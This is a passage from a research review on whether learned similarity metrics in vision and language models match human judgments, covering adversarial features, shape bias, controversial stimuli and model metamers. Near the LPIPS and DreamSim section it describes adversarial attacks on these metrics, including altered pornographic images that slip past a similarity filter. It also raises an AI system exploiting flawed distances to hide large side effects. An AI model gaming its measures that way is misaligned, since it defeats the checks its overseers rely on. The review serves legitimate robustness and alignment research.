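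Their main criticism of the Aristotelian hypothesis concerns the search for the best layers. The threshold for CKA depends mostly on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, even if the best score comes from a different pair. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the score does, calibration can remove or reverse a trend. The table gives the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models.

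| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed middle or final layers, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. The evidence either way is limited, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each and all four families are several generations old.

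The trends also depend on how researchers process the representations before comparing them. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values. Leaving out this step is also reasonable, but in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models it reversed the trend for CKA, from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend for neighbor overlap, which had survived calibration, from 0.84 to −0.92.

If two models agreed on the order of all distances, designers could convert one model's distances into the other's with a single curve. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in an idealized setting where two models have different training objectives. For one value of a training parameter, a squared distance of D in one model approaches 2(1 − exp(−D)) in the other. Squared distances of 1 and 4 then become 1.26 and 1.96, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.6.

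For the 136 pairs of real vision and language models, the best increasing curve typically explained only about 0.1% more of the disagreement than a straight line did. Most of the disagreement was therefore about which pairs of items are farther apart, and no change to the scale can remove that disagreement.

### Similarity without training

Shuffling the items shows what score two models would get if they were unrelated, but models can be related for uninteresting reasons. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained models of the same architectures. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbor overlap was also higher for the untrained models (0.592 compared with 0.435).

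These scores are uncalibrated, which is a particular problem for CKA. But the chance level for 5 neighbors among 800 problems is only 0.6%, so luck can't explain the neighbor overlap. Still, even a network with random weights tends to turn similar inputs into similar numbers, so problems with the same format and many of the same words probably end up close together in any such network.

Usama and Chang conclude that training makes language models less similar. Training could also replace superficial similarities with learned ones that the models only partly share, and the lower similarity score would then hide some real convergence. Either way, researchers who want to show that learning causes convergence should compare trained models with untrained ones as well as with shuffled data.

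They also found that agreement depends on the stage of processing. They trained a simple classifier to predict from each layer whether the model would answer correctly, and split each model at the first layer where the classifier's predictions were better than chance. The average CKA was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. Two models can therefore encode a problem similarly and then process it very differently, so agreement on a human-concept distance in one layer does not show that the models use the same distance when they choose an answer.

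### What models share and what people use

If ten models all learned to compare only backgrounds, as in the earlier example of animals on grass and vehicles on roads, they would agree perfectly with one another and all be wrong about a dog on a road. Adding more models trained on the same kind of photographs would not reveal the mistake. Real models often have overlapping training data, and Usama and Chang cite research that identifies this overlap as one cause of the models' similarity.

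Disagreement between models is more informative, because two models that disagree can't both be right. If one model shares a fraction p of its neighbors with the intended metric and another shares a fraction q, the two models must share at least p + q − 1 with each other. At an overlap of 0.16, the highest that Huh and colleagues found, p + q is at most 1.16, so at least one model gets no more than 58% of the neighbors right. This conclusion assumes that the intended metric gives a picture and its caption the same neighbors.

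Researchers need data from people to learn whether the structure that models share is also the structure they share with humans. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reduced the representations of each of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions, using 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects. It then matched dimensions one to one between every pair of models and gave each dimension a universality score, which is near 0 if the dimension matches other models only by chance and 1 if it recurs perfectly in all of them. The highest score was 0.54, whereas repeating the analysis on the same model typically gave 0.84.

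When people looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension, they saw no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions at least partly concerned kinds of things, such as animals or food. These results fit the idea that models share dimensions that people also use.

Models with more universal dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of the choices on average, compared with 37% for the other half. Even that 42% is only about a quarter of the way from guessing (33%) to the noise ceiling (about 67%).

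The less universal dimensions also contributed about as much to each model's similarities as the universal ones. A model's distance therefore mixes dimensions that many models share with dimensions that are mostly specific to that model. Designers who want a human-concept distance could give the universal dimensions more weight, but they would still need human judgments to set the weights.

Neither parameter count nor ImageNet accuracy was related to how universal a model's dimensions were. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models converge as they improve, although Huh and colleagues measured ability on a wider range of tasks and used a different score for agreement.

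*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found a similar pattern in brain data. The study examined more than 200,000 dimensions from many vision networks and measured how well each could be predicted from other networks and from brain scans of eight people looking at the same 872 photographs. Most dimensions were specific to one network and did not match the brain. The dimensions shared by nearly all the trained networks matched it best, and reducing each network to fewer than 10 of these hardly lowered its similarity to the brain.

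Universal dimensions are more similar to the brain partly because the dimensions along which the photographs vary most are easier to predict from anything. Among networks that differed only in their random starting values, the correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was 0.61, but it fell to 0.29 after Chen and Bonner adjusted for this variation. The embedding of people's odd-one-out choices described earlier has 68 dimensions, so a match based on fewer than 10 probably misses much of what people use to judge similarity.

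Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, because even random filters respond to regularities in natural pictures. These dimensions matched the brain much less closely than those shared by trained networks. Many networks can therefore share a dimension that people don't use.

It is also unclear how far the link between shared and human dimensions extends. Huh and colleagues note that developers often try to build systems that think or perform like people, which could push models toward human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Most of the 162 vision models were likewise built for tasks that people find useful. Systems built for very different purposes might share dimensions that people do not have.

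## Experiments on features that predict well but that people do not use

Many dimensions inside a vision model mean nothing to people. Some may be by-products of training, but others are predictive features, which help reduce training error whether or not people notice them. A distance built on such features can work well on ordinary data and still differ from people's judgments of similarity.

### Useful features and robust features

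In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that help to classify pictures but that people cannot see. Researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples, such as the panda that a classifier took for a gibbon, as malfunctions. Most later work on the subject starts from the paper's definitions and main experiment.

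They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let y be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if the correlation stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

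E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second condition is called non-robust. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels whose brightness varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, but each pixel is on average 0.03 brighter for dogs and 0.03 darker for cats. People would hardly notice this difference. But averaging over all the pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average brightness gives the right class 99.9% of the time, and its correlation with the class is 0.95. An adversary who darkens every pixel of the dogs by 0.06, and brightens the cats by the same amount, changes the correlation to −0.95. The animal's outline is much harder to reverse, but nothing in ordinary training favors it, because both features reduce the error.

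### A training set that looks mislabeled

To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then altered each training picture very slightly so that the classifier put it in a chosen class, and relabeled it with that class. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog so that the classifier took it for a cat, then label it "cat". People still see a dog, so the label looks wrong to them.

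In one version of the new training set, they chose the new classes at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule under which, for example, every dog becomes a cat and every cat becomes a bird. They trained new classifiers on these sets and tested them on ordinary pictures with the correct labels. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
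|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because a classifier that had learned the visible features would call every ordinary dog a cat and score close to zero. Only the tiny alterations connected the label "cat" to real cats, so they must have contained information useful for recognizing cats.

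### What such features do to a distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analyzed a simple case in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. The best classifier then measures a difference δ between two pictures by

d² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where the matrix Σ records how much the features vary within a class. This is the learned metric described earlier, with M = Σ⁻¹. If the outline has a variance of 1 and some fine pattern has a variance of 0.01, a change of 0.1 in the pattern counts as much as a change of 1 in the outline. Two pictures that look identical to people can therefore be far apart. In this setting, the vulnerability to attack comes entirely from the mismatch between this metric and the ordinary distance between pixel values.

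Adversarial training, which trains a model on pictures altered to fool it, reduces the mismatch. According to their formula, it replaces each variance s by

s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4)

where c grows with the size of the alterations. With c = 0.1, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become about 1.19 and 0.14, so a unit of change in the pattern counts 2.9 times as much as one in the outline, down from 10 times. However, this moves the metric toward pixel distance, which, as the dog-like cat showed, is not the intended metric either.

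### Replies and later tests

The journal *Distill* published several replies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for alterations that fooled one classifier but not ten others trained on the same data. These alterations fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for alterations made in the standard way. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, accuracy on ordinary pictures was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for the standard alterations. These results indicate that some adversarial examples contain no features that help classify ordinary pictures.

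In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this. They had claimed only that fixing bugs would not remove every adversarial example, since some come from useful features. They also pointed out that the alterations with no useful features were the ones that did not fool other models, which suggests that models share non-robust features. If so, agreement between models is even weaker evidence that they have learned human concepts.

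Gabriel Goh raised a different problem in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Altering a picture toward "cat" can leave faint traces of visible cat features, and with random labels a new classifier could learn from those traces. The fixed-rule version rules this out because its much stronger visible features all point to the wrong label, so its 43.7% is better evidence than the 63.3% from the random-label version.

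In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) treated the result as a case of learning from another model's errors, and showed that training on wrong labels also works with unaltered pictures. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that tends to label green pictures as frogs. A new model trained on those labels learns to associate green with frogs, and this helps because the association is correct often enough.

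Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) limited the claim further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made "robust" pictures, which contain only the features that an adversarially trained classifier uses, and "non-robust" pictures, which contain only those that an ordinary classifier uses. They then trained networks on each kind in several ways. On the Tiny-ImageNet data set, a new classifier trained on the non-robust pictures reached 64.5% of the accuracy it had when trained on natural ones, but a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures, reached only 14.1%. With the robust pictures, the classifier reached 88.0% and the diffusion model 86.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. The test is somewhat unfair, since diffusion models may have non-robust features of their own.

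Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another explanation. A network often represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap (superposition). An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features that all overlap with the same target feature, and the small effects add up. In a toy network with 100 features and 20 units, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could measure overlap only indirectly. If they are right, a network might represent mostly features that people use and still be easy to fool because those features overlap too much.

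Non-robust features also affect unaltered pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary classifier alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the adversarially trained one alone on 4.3%. When Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from the second group, the ordinary classifier got 31.8% of those pictures right. They infer that the detail had misled it. But the group contained only pictures that this classifier had got wrong, so its score started at zero and any disturbance could only raise it. Cropping 2% from the edges also moved about a third of the pictures out of this group and a similar number of others into it, so many were probably borderline.

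### Shape against texture

Shortcut learning means relying on features that work in training but fail in cases the designers care about. These features can be visible, as when a model recognizes dogs by the grass around them or by their fur.

The standard test of texture uses 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a car filled with a bear's fur. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, recount that people usually answer by shape, while Robert Geirhos and others found that neural networks answered by texture. A model's shape bias is

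(answers by shape) / (answers by shape + answers by texture)

Wolff and colleagues also measured error consistency, which is whether a model and a person get the same pictures wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If both are right on 80% of pictures, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% by chance alone. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. The table gives these scores, along with accuracy on distorted or otherwise unusual pictures. ViT-22B is a very large image classifier, OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and Imagen is a picture generator that researchers have used as a classifier.

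| | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.26 | 80% |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.60 | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.96 | 0.37 | 72% |

The last row required no further training. Blurring the test pictures removed fine texture, and the same network then relied on shape about as much as people do. Wolff and colleagues suggest that the blur imitates human vision, because the participants saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, too briefly for the eye to pass on much fine detail. They also think blur explains Imagen's high score, since Imagen shrinks pictures before processing them.

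Training can change shape bias too. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift toward shape in vision models trained with guidance from language, and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports one from training that imitates how children's vision develops. Athreya and Malladi's silhouette task showed that the newest models can use shape when they have nothing else, but these models might still prefer texture when it is available.

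The test ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture, so a model that answers 10 pictures by shape and gives nonsense answers to the other 1,190 has a shape bias of 1. The textures can also carry shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows pictures in which outlines from the texture image remain visible. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead suppressed one kind of feature at a time and measured the effect. It found that classifiers of everyday photographs rely mostly on local shape, such as the form of a small part, while models for other kinds of pictures rely more on color or texture. The original finding may therefore have been partly about local versus overall shape.

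### Whether more accurate models are more like people

For years, networks that recognized objects better also predicted activity in the primate visual system better, but *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that this trend has reversed. Predictions of how neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex respond to pictures improved as networks approached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse as accuracy rose further. The best networks up to that point explained about half of the variance in the responses. EVA-02, a 2023 model that classifies pictures more accurately than people, predicted the responses no better than a small network from 2019.

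Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal when they studied which parts of a picture matter. Participants in an online game marked the parts that help to identify an object, and the researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. An adversarially trained network matched best, capturing about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched less well, apparently because they used features such as backgrounds and watermarks. Training networks to use the parts that people marked made them more human-like on both measures, so the divergence isn't inevitable.

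*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) cites research in which newer networks predicted people's ratings of perceptual similarity less well than older ones did. But *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that agreement with primate behavior kept improving as models and data sets grew, while agreement with the brain leveled off. These results are compatible if larger models increasingly give the same answers as people for different reasons.

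Some loss of agreement follows mathematically from higher accuracy. A model that never makes a mistake has an error consistency of exactly 0 with everyone, because it agrees with a person only when the person is right, which is the rate of agreement expected by chance. Models that are somewhat more accurate than people can still make similar mistakes. Four did so in the silhouette task, all of them commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other models that beat people on that task typically had about 78% as much error consistency with people as people have with each other. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found, using distorted pictures, that one person's mistakes predict another person's answers better than any model's mistakes do.

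Accuracy therefore seems to matter less than what a model learns from. This fits the earlier finding that networks trained on captions agree with people's similarity judgments better than those trained on labels. The evidence on language models is more mixed. Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models made more human-like similarity judgments, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, conclude the opposite about post-training, the broader stage that includes instruction tuning. The effect may depend on which kind of behavior researchers compare.

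### Compression and typicality in language models

Language models can also group things in ways that are more useful for prediction than for people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. It clustered the embeddings of more than 40 language models and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55. BERT, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as some models a hundred times larger.

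The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.15 for most models that generate text and 0.38 for BERT. Layers that separated the categories best were worse at typicality.

Shani and colleagues then asked how efficiently the categories summarize the items. They scored each way of dividing N items into categories by

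L = I + βD

The complexity I is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. If category c contains n_c items,

I = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

The distortion D is the average squared distance from an item to the center of its category in the model's embedding space, and its weight, β, is set to 1. A lower L means a better balance between few, broad categories and tight ones.

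For example, suppose a model places a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a penguin at 5 and a salmon at 6. People put the three birds together and the salmon on its own. This grouping gives I = 0.81 and D = 3.5, so L is 4.31. Grouping the robin with the sparrow and the penguin with the salmon gives I = 1 and D = 0.25, so L is only 1.25.

The models' clusters always had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people, and that people keep less compact categories because these are useful for flexible reasoning. But the comparison favors the models, because it measures distortion in their own embedding spaces, and the clustering method chooses clusters that keep this distortion small. In a space based on human judgments, the penguin might be close to the robin, and the human categories might have the lower L. The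 result is therefore good evidence that the models arrange items differently from people, but weak evidence that people compress less.

The typicality result doesn't depend on this measure, but it covers only plain closeness between embeddings. Most of the correlations also come from a model's input layer, before the model has processed any context. A model may well store typicality in some other form. Still, designers who used these distances unchanged would get roughly the right categories but the wrong distances within them.

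### Wrong concepts or additional ones

A model that disagrees with people might have the wrong concepts, or it might have the human concepts and use other features as well. Suppose people compare pictures only by how animal-like their subjects are, and a model's squared distance is

d² = (difference in animacy)² + (difference in fine pattern)²

If all the pictures in a triplet have the same fine pattern, the last term is zero and the model agrees with people. But a model that compares flesh instead of animacy would still group a steak with a dog even then.

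The blurring experiment favors the second reading, at least for OpenCLIP, because the network must have been able to recognize things by shape beforehand. The linear maps that brought several models close to people's odd-one-out choices without retraining them also favor it. But the same kind of map did little for a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, which may lack some of the concepts. The decline in how well networks predict neurons also suggests that something is missing, because Linsley and colleagues' method fits a linear formula to each network's units, and such a formula could give zero weight to additional features. However, the method first reduces the number of dimensions, which might discard the human-like ones.

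A model may also have the right kind of concept but draw its boundary slightly wrong. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples and alignment, describes a network that learned to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. It made no errors on 10 million random points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres. The spheres differed only in radius, so no additional feature was involved.

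To separate these readings, researchers could fit a correction that removes or reweights features to one set of judgments, then test it on things that were not in that set. The new triplets should include cases where the features people use conflict, such as a live dog, a live fish and a stuffed toy dog. If the model has the human concepts as well as others, the corrected distances should match people's even on these triplets. If it has the wrong concepts, errors should remain there after any correction that generalizes. For typicality, researchers could fit the correction to judgments about birds and test it on furniture. They must settle on the correction before testing it, because a flexible enough one can make almost any representation fit the judgments used to choose it.

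Additional features would be easier to deal with than wrong concepts, but they still matter when the distance is used to limit side effects, because a search can exploit any that remain. Adversarial training is the usual way to suppress them. A commenter on the essay points out that it normally relies on the assumption that anything close enough to a labeled example has the same label. For pictures, small pixel changes are a workable stand-in for "close enough". For an AI system that changes the world, designers would need to know which changes are small in the way people care about, but they wanted the distance in order to measure that.

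## Tests with images and sounds built to separate model from human

Ordinary photographs seldom reveal which features a model uses, because features that people ignore often lead to the same answers as the ones people use. A more demanding test uses inputs designed so that the model and people are likely to disagree.

### Searching for disagreements

In the 2019 discussion of distance functions described earlier, one participant proposed attacking a model, M1, using a more accurate model, M2. A program searches for inputs on which the two disagree, for example by adjusting a picture step by step to increase the disagreement. Paid workers then flag the inputs that M1 got wrong. Ordinary adversarial examples fit this pattern if M2 is the rule that a picture has the same label as the closest labeled picture. This rule is poor in general but accurate very close to a labeled picture.

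Such a search makes better use of people's answers than random sampling. If two models agree on 99% of photographs, 500 random photographs will contain only about five disagreements, and people's answers to the other 495 can't show which model is more human-like. If a search finds 500 disagreements, every answer counts against at least one model. The search can also reach inputs that the original distribution would almost never produce, where the bound from random sampling guarantees little.

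Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, turned this idea into a formal method. They give the example of a network that has to tell pets from wild animals. Owners usually photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could learn to tell the cameras apart instead of the animals. It would agree with people on nearly every ordinary photograph, but not on a wolf photographed with a phone.

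A controversial stimulus is an input that two models confidently put in different classes. To construct a picture that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, Golan and colleagues start from random noise and adjust the pixels to raise the score

min{A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7)}

where A(7) is the probability, according to model A, that the picture contains a 7. Suppose A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.10 to a 3, while B gives 0.90 to a 3 and 0.20 to a 7. The four terms are then 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, so the score is 0.80. If both models were confident that the picture showed a 7, the score would be close to zero. Pictures needed a score of at least 0.75 to count as controversial.

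In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The controversial pictures came from all 36 pairings of nine models. When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, people usually saw no digit at all, so both models were wrong. According to the 2019 proposal, the more accurate model should be right about most disagreements. This is plausible for ordinary pictures, but an unrestricted search can easily produce pictures that both models get wrong.

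The model that best predicted people's ratings had learned what each digit looks like, and it classified a picture by finding the digit that best accounted for it. An ordinary classifier learns only to tell the digits apart, but ordinary classifiers better predicted people's ratings of the 100 ordinary digits. In a second experiment, with 60 people and small pictures of objects, a model that combined both kinds of learning did best overall, but an ordinary classifier did best on the natural pictures. A test on familiar pictures can therefore rank models differently from a test that includes constructed ones. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

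An older method, maximum differentiation competition, suits distances better because it compares models that each output a single number. It alters the input to change one model's output as much as possible while holding the other's fixed. For example, if two metrics both put an altered photograph at distance 1 from the original, a program could look for further alterations that keep the first distance at 1 but raise the second to 5. If people think the new version is no more different from the original than the previous one was, the second metric is wrong. But these methods, like the search for disagreements between two AligNet students, cannot find errors that both models share.

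### Attacks on LPIPS and DreamSim

LPIPS and DreamSim are distances between pictures that researchers fitted to human judgments. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) runs both pictures through an image classifier and compares the activations at several layers. If oⱼ(x) is the list of activations at layer j for one position in picture x, the distance is

d(x, y) = Σⱼ average over positions of ‖wⱼ ⊙ (oⱼ(x) − oⱼ(y))‖²

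where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The weights wⱼ come from people's choices of which of two distorted pictures is closer to an original. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested LPIPS on 12,227 such choices about which everyone asked had agreed. It matched 92.4% of them, compared with 79.7% for a plain distance between pixels.

DreamSim joins a picture's representations from DINO and two versions of CLIP into one list of numbers. The distance between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. DreamSim's developers tuned these networks on NIGHTS, a collection of human choices about pictures that differ in properties such as pose, color and the number of items. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamSim matches 96.16% of the NIGHTS choices.

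Both distances fail badly when pictures are altered to fool them. Ghildyal and Liu took cases where LPIPS agreed with people about which of two pictures was closer to an original, then altered the closer picture to make LPIPS rate it as farther away than the other. Faint changes across the whole picture reversed 78% of the rankings, and changing a single pixel reversed 82%. The pictures were only 64 pixels on a side, so a single changed pixel is easier to notice than in an ordinary photograph. They inspected the altered pictures themselves and assumed that people's choices would stay the same.

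They also selected 2,726 alterations that had fooled LPIPS and were hard to see, strengthened them slightly, and tried them on 18 other measures of similarity, including other versions of LPIPS. The alterations reversed 10% to 43% of a measure's correct rankings, depending on the measure. Different measures therefore share some errors, which a search for disagreements between them would miss.

Ghazanfari and colleagues altered 500 photographs to move DreamSim's representation of each as far as possible. They limited each alteration to a size of 1, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a photograph is 224 pixels on a side, the typical change to a pixel value is less than one brightness level out of 255. DreamSim gives a distance of 0 between a photograph and an exact copy, but the average distance to the altered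 copy was about 0.6, similar to the distances it gives between photographs of quite different things. On NIGHTS, alterations of size 1 reduced DreamSim's agreement with people to 16.66%, and alterations of size 2 reduced it to 0.93%. Guessing would score 50%, so the attacker could reverse almost every answer.

These attacks produce large measured distances between pictures that look the same. An AI system trying to keep its measured side effects small would exploit the opposite error, in which a large change has a small distance. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They built a filter that gives each picture the label of the most similar picture in a labeled collection, then altered pornographic pictures to reduce their measured distance from harmless ones. With DreamSim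 as the distance, the filter caught 95.6% of the original pictures and 5.4% of the altered ones. The attack used DreamSim's network but did not need access to the labeled collection.

### Making a learned distance robust

*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) applied one defense, adversarial training, to LPIPS. For distortions produced by neural networks, the score under attack rose from 70.0% to 75.2%, while the score on unaltered pictures fell only from 83.5% to 83.0%. The score on unaltered pictures fell most for traditional distortions such as blur, by 3.6 points.

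This robustness depended heavily on the attack. In the R-LPIPS paper, when the attack altered one of the two distorted pictures, scores ranged from 55% to 75% across six kinds of distortion. Croce and colleagues used a different search method, altered the original picture, and allowed changes only half as large. Under this attack, R-LPIPS matched people 7.0% of the time.

LipSim offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. Its developers trained a network to imitate DreamSim, but restricted it so that its output can never move farther than its input. The distance from an altered picture x + δ then satisfies

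|d(x, y) − d(x + δ, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration. This is the smoothness assumption described earlier, applied to pixels and proved for the learned distance. If LipSim puts two candidates at distances 0.30 and 0.50 from a picture, and their representations are 0.8 apart, no alteration of the picture smaller than 0.20/0.8 = 0.25 can reverse the ranking.

The guarantee reduces accuracy. The version with the strongest guarantees matched 82.89% of the NIGHTS choices, 13 points fewer than DreamSim. It provably kept the correct answer for 66.39% of them under any alteration of size 0.14, but for only 23.46% at size 0.42. The attacks on DreamSim used alterations of size up to 3. The guarantee also doesn't show that the distance is right, since a distance of zero between all pictures would satisfy the inequality.

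Croce and colleagues gained robustness with much less loss by training CLIP to keep its representation of an altered picture close to the original CLIP's representation of the unaltered one. The training required no human similarity judgments. The table gives the share of human choices that each distance matched in their tests. BAPPS is the collection of distorted pictures that LPIPS was designed for. The alterations in the tests changed no color value by more than 4 levels out of 255.

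| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS under attack | BAPPS | BAPPS under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Robust training improved CLIP's match with people even on unaltered pictures, though it made CLIP worse at classification. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses non-robust features, which people don't use. In the filter test, robust CLIP caught 92.2% of pornographic pictures before the attack and 75.0% after it.

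However, under attack, even the best distance in the table did worse than guessing on BAPPS. Many BAPPS comparisons are between two slightly different distortions of the same small picture, so a small error is probably enough to reverse the ranking. A distance that is robust on clear comparisons may therefore still fail on close ones.

### Inputs that a model cannot tell apart

Two different mixtures of light can look exactly the same color to people. Psychologists call such stimuli metamers and have used them to work out which differences the eye discards. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) built metamers for neural networks to find out whether networks discard the same differences as people.

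Researchers chose a natural picture or sound and recorded a network's activations for it at one stage of processing. They then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. The result is called a metamer. All later stages depend only on these activations, so they matched too, including the final classification. Any distance that uses only that stage or later ones is therefore close to zero between the original and the metamer. If people see a dog in the original and noise in the metamer, the distance leaves out almost everything that matters to them.

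People sorted the pictures into 16 categories. They recognized metamers from the early stages of ten standard vision networks, but did little better than chance (about 6%) on those from the last stages. The networks recognized these metamers as well as they recognized the originals. The same happened with two speech-recognition networks, where people had to pick the spoken word from 793 possibilities. Many of the late-stage metamers looked or sounded like noise.

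Late-stage metamers were harder to recognize than natural pictures or sounds in every network, including those trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training made the metamers of every vision network tested more recognizable, and usually did the same for sounds. Training with random alterations of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this effect. Changing a network to avoid aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a system samples a picture too coarsely, helped mainly at intermediate stages.

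Croce and colleagues got a similar result for distances. They started from a gray picture and adjusted it to bring its representation close to that of a photograph. The adjusted picture looked like noise with ordinary CLIP, but with robust CLIP it showed roughly what was in the photograph.

Still, a more robust network does not necessarily have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and metamer recognizability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of one network, and one had much more recognizable metamers than the other.

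The two tests detect opposite errors. A robust network gives the same answer for pictures that look identical to people, but it may also give that answer for pictures that look completely different to them. Metamers reveal this second error. For example, faint changes to a picture would barely affect a network that responds only to average brightness, but a photo of a dog and a gray square with the same average brightness could be metamers for it.

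Networks that better predicted brain activity did not reliably have more recognizable metamers either. None of the correlations between prediction score and metamer recognizability was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and for auditory cortex as a whole the correlation was −0.06. The prediction scores mostly use responses to natural pictures and sounds, in which many properties occur together. A network that detects one property can therefore predict the brain's response to another, but a metamer search can produce an image or sound that has one without the other.

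Other networks also usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers, and people's success at recognizing metamers closely tracked that of other networks. A network therefore ignores many differences that other networks detect. Developers could use other networks to screen for the worst errors before asking people, although this would miss errors that the networks share.

The test is a lenient check on distance, because people only had to name the category. The model's distance between a picture of a brown dog and its metamer is almost zero, yet the metamer would pass even if it looked like a white dog of another breed. Feather and colleagues chose recognition because people can notice differences unrelated to the task the network learned.

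### Adjusting the pictures to people's answers

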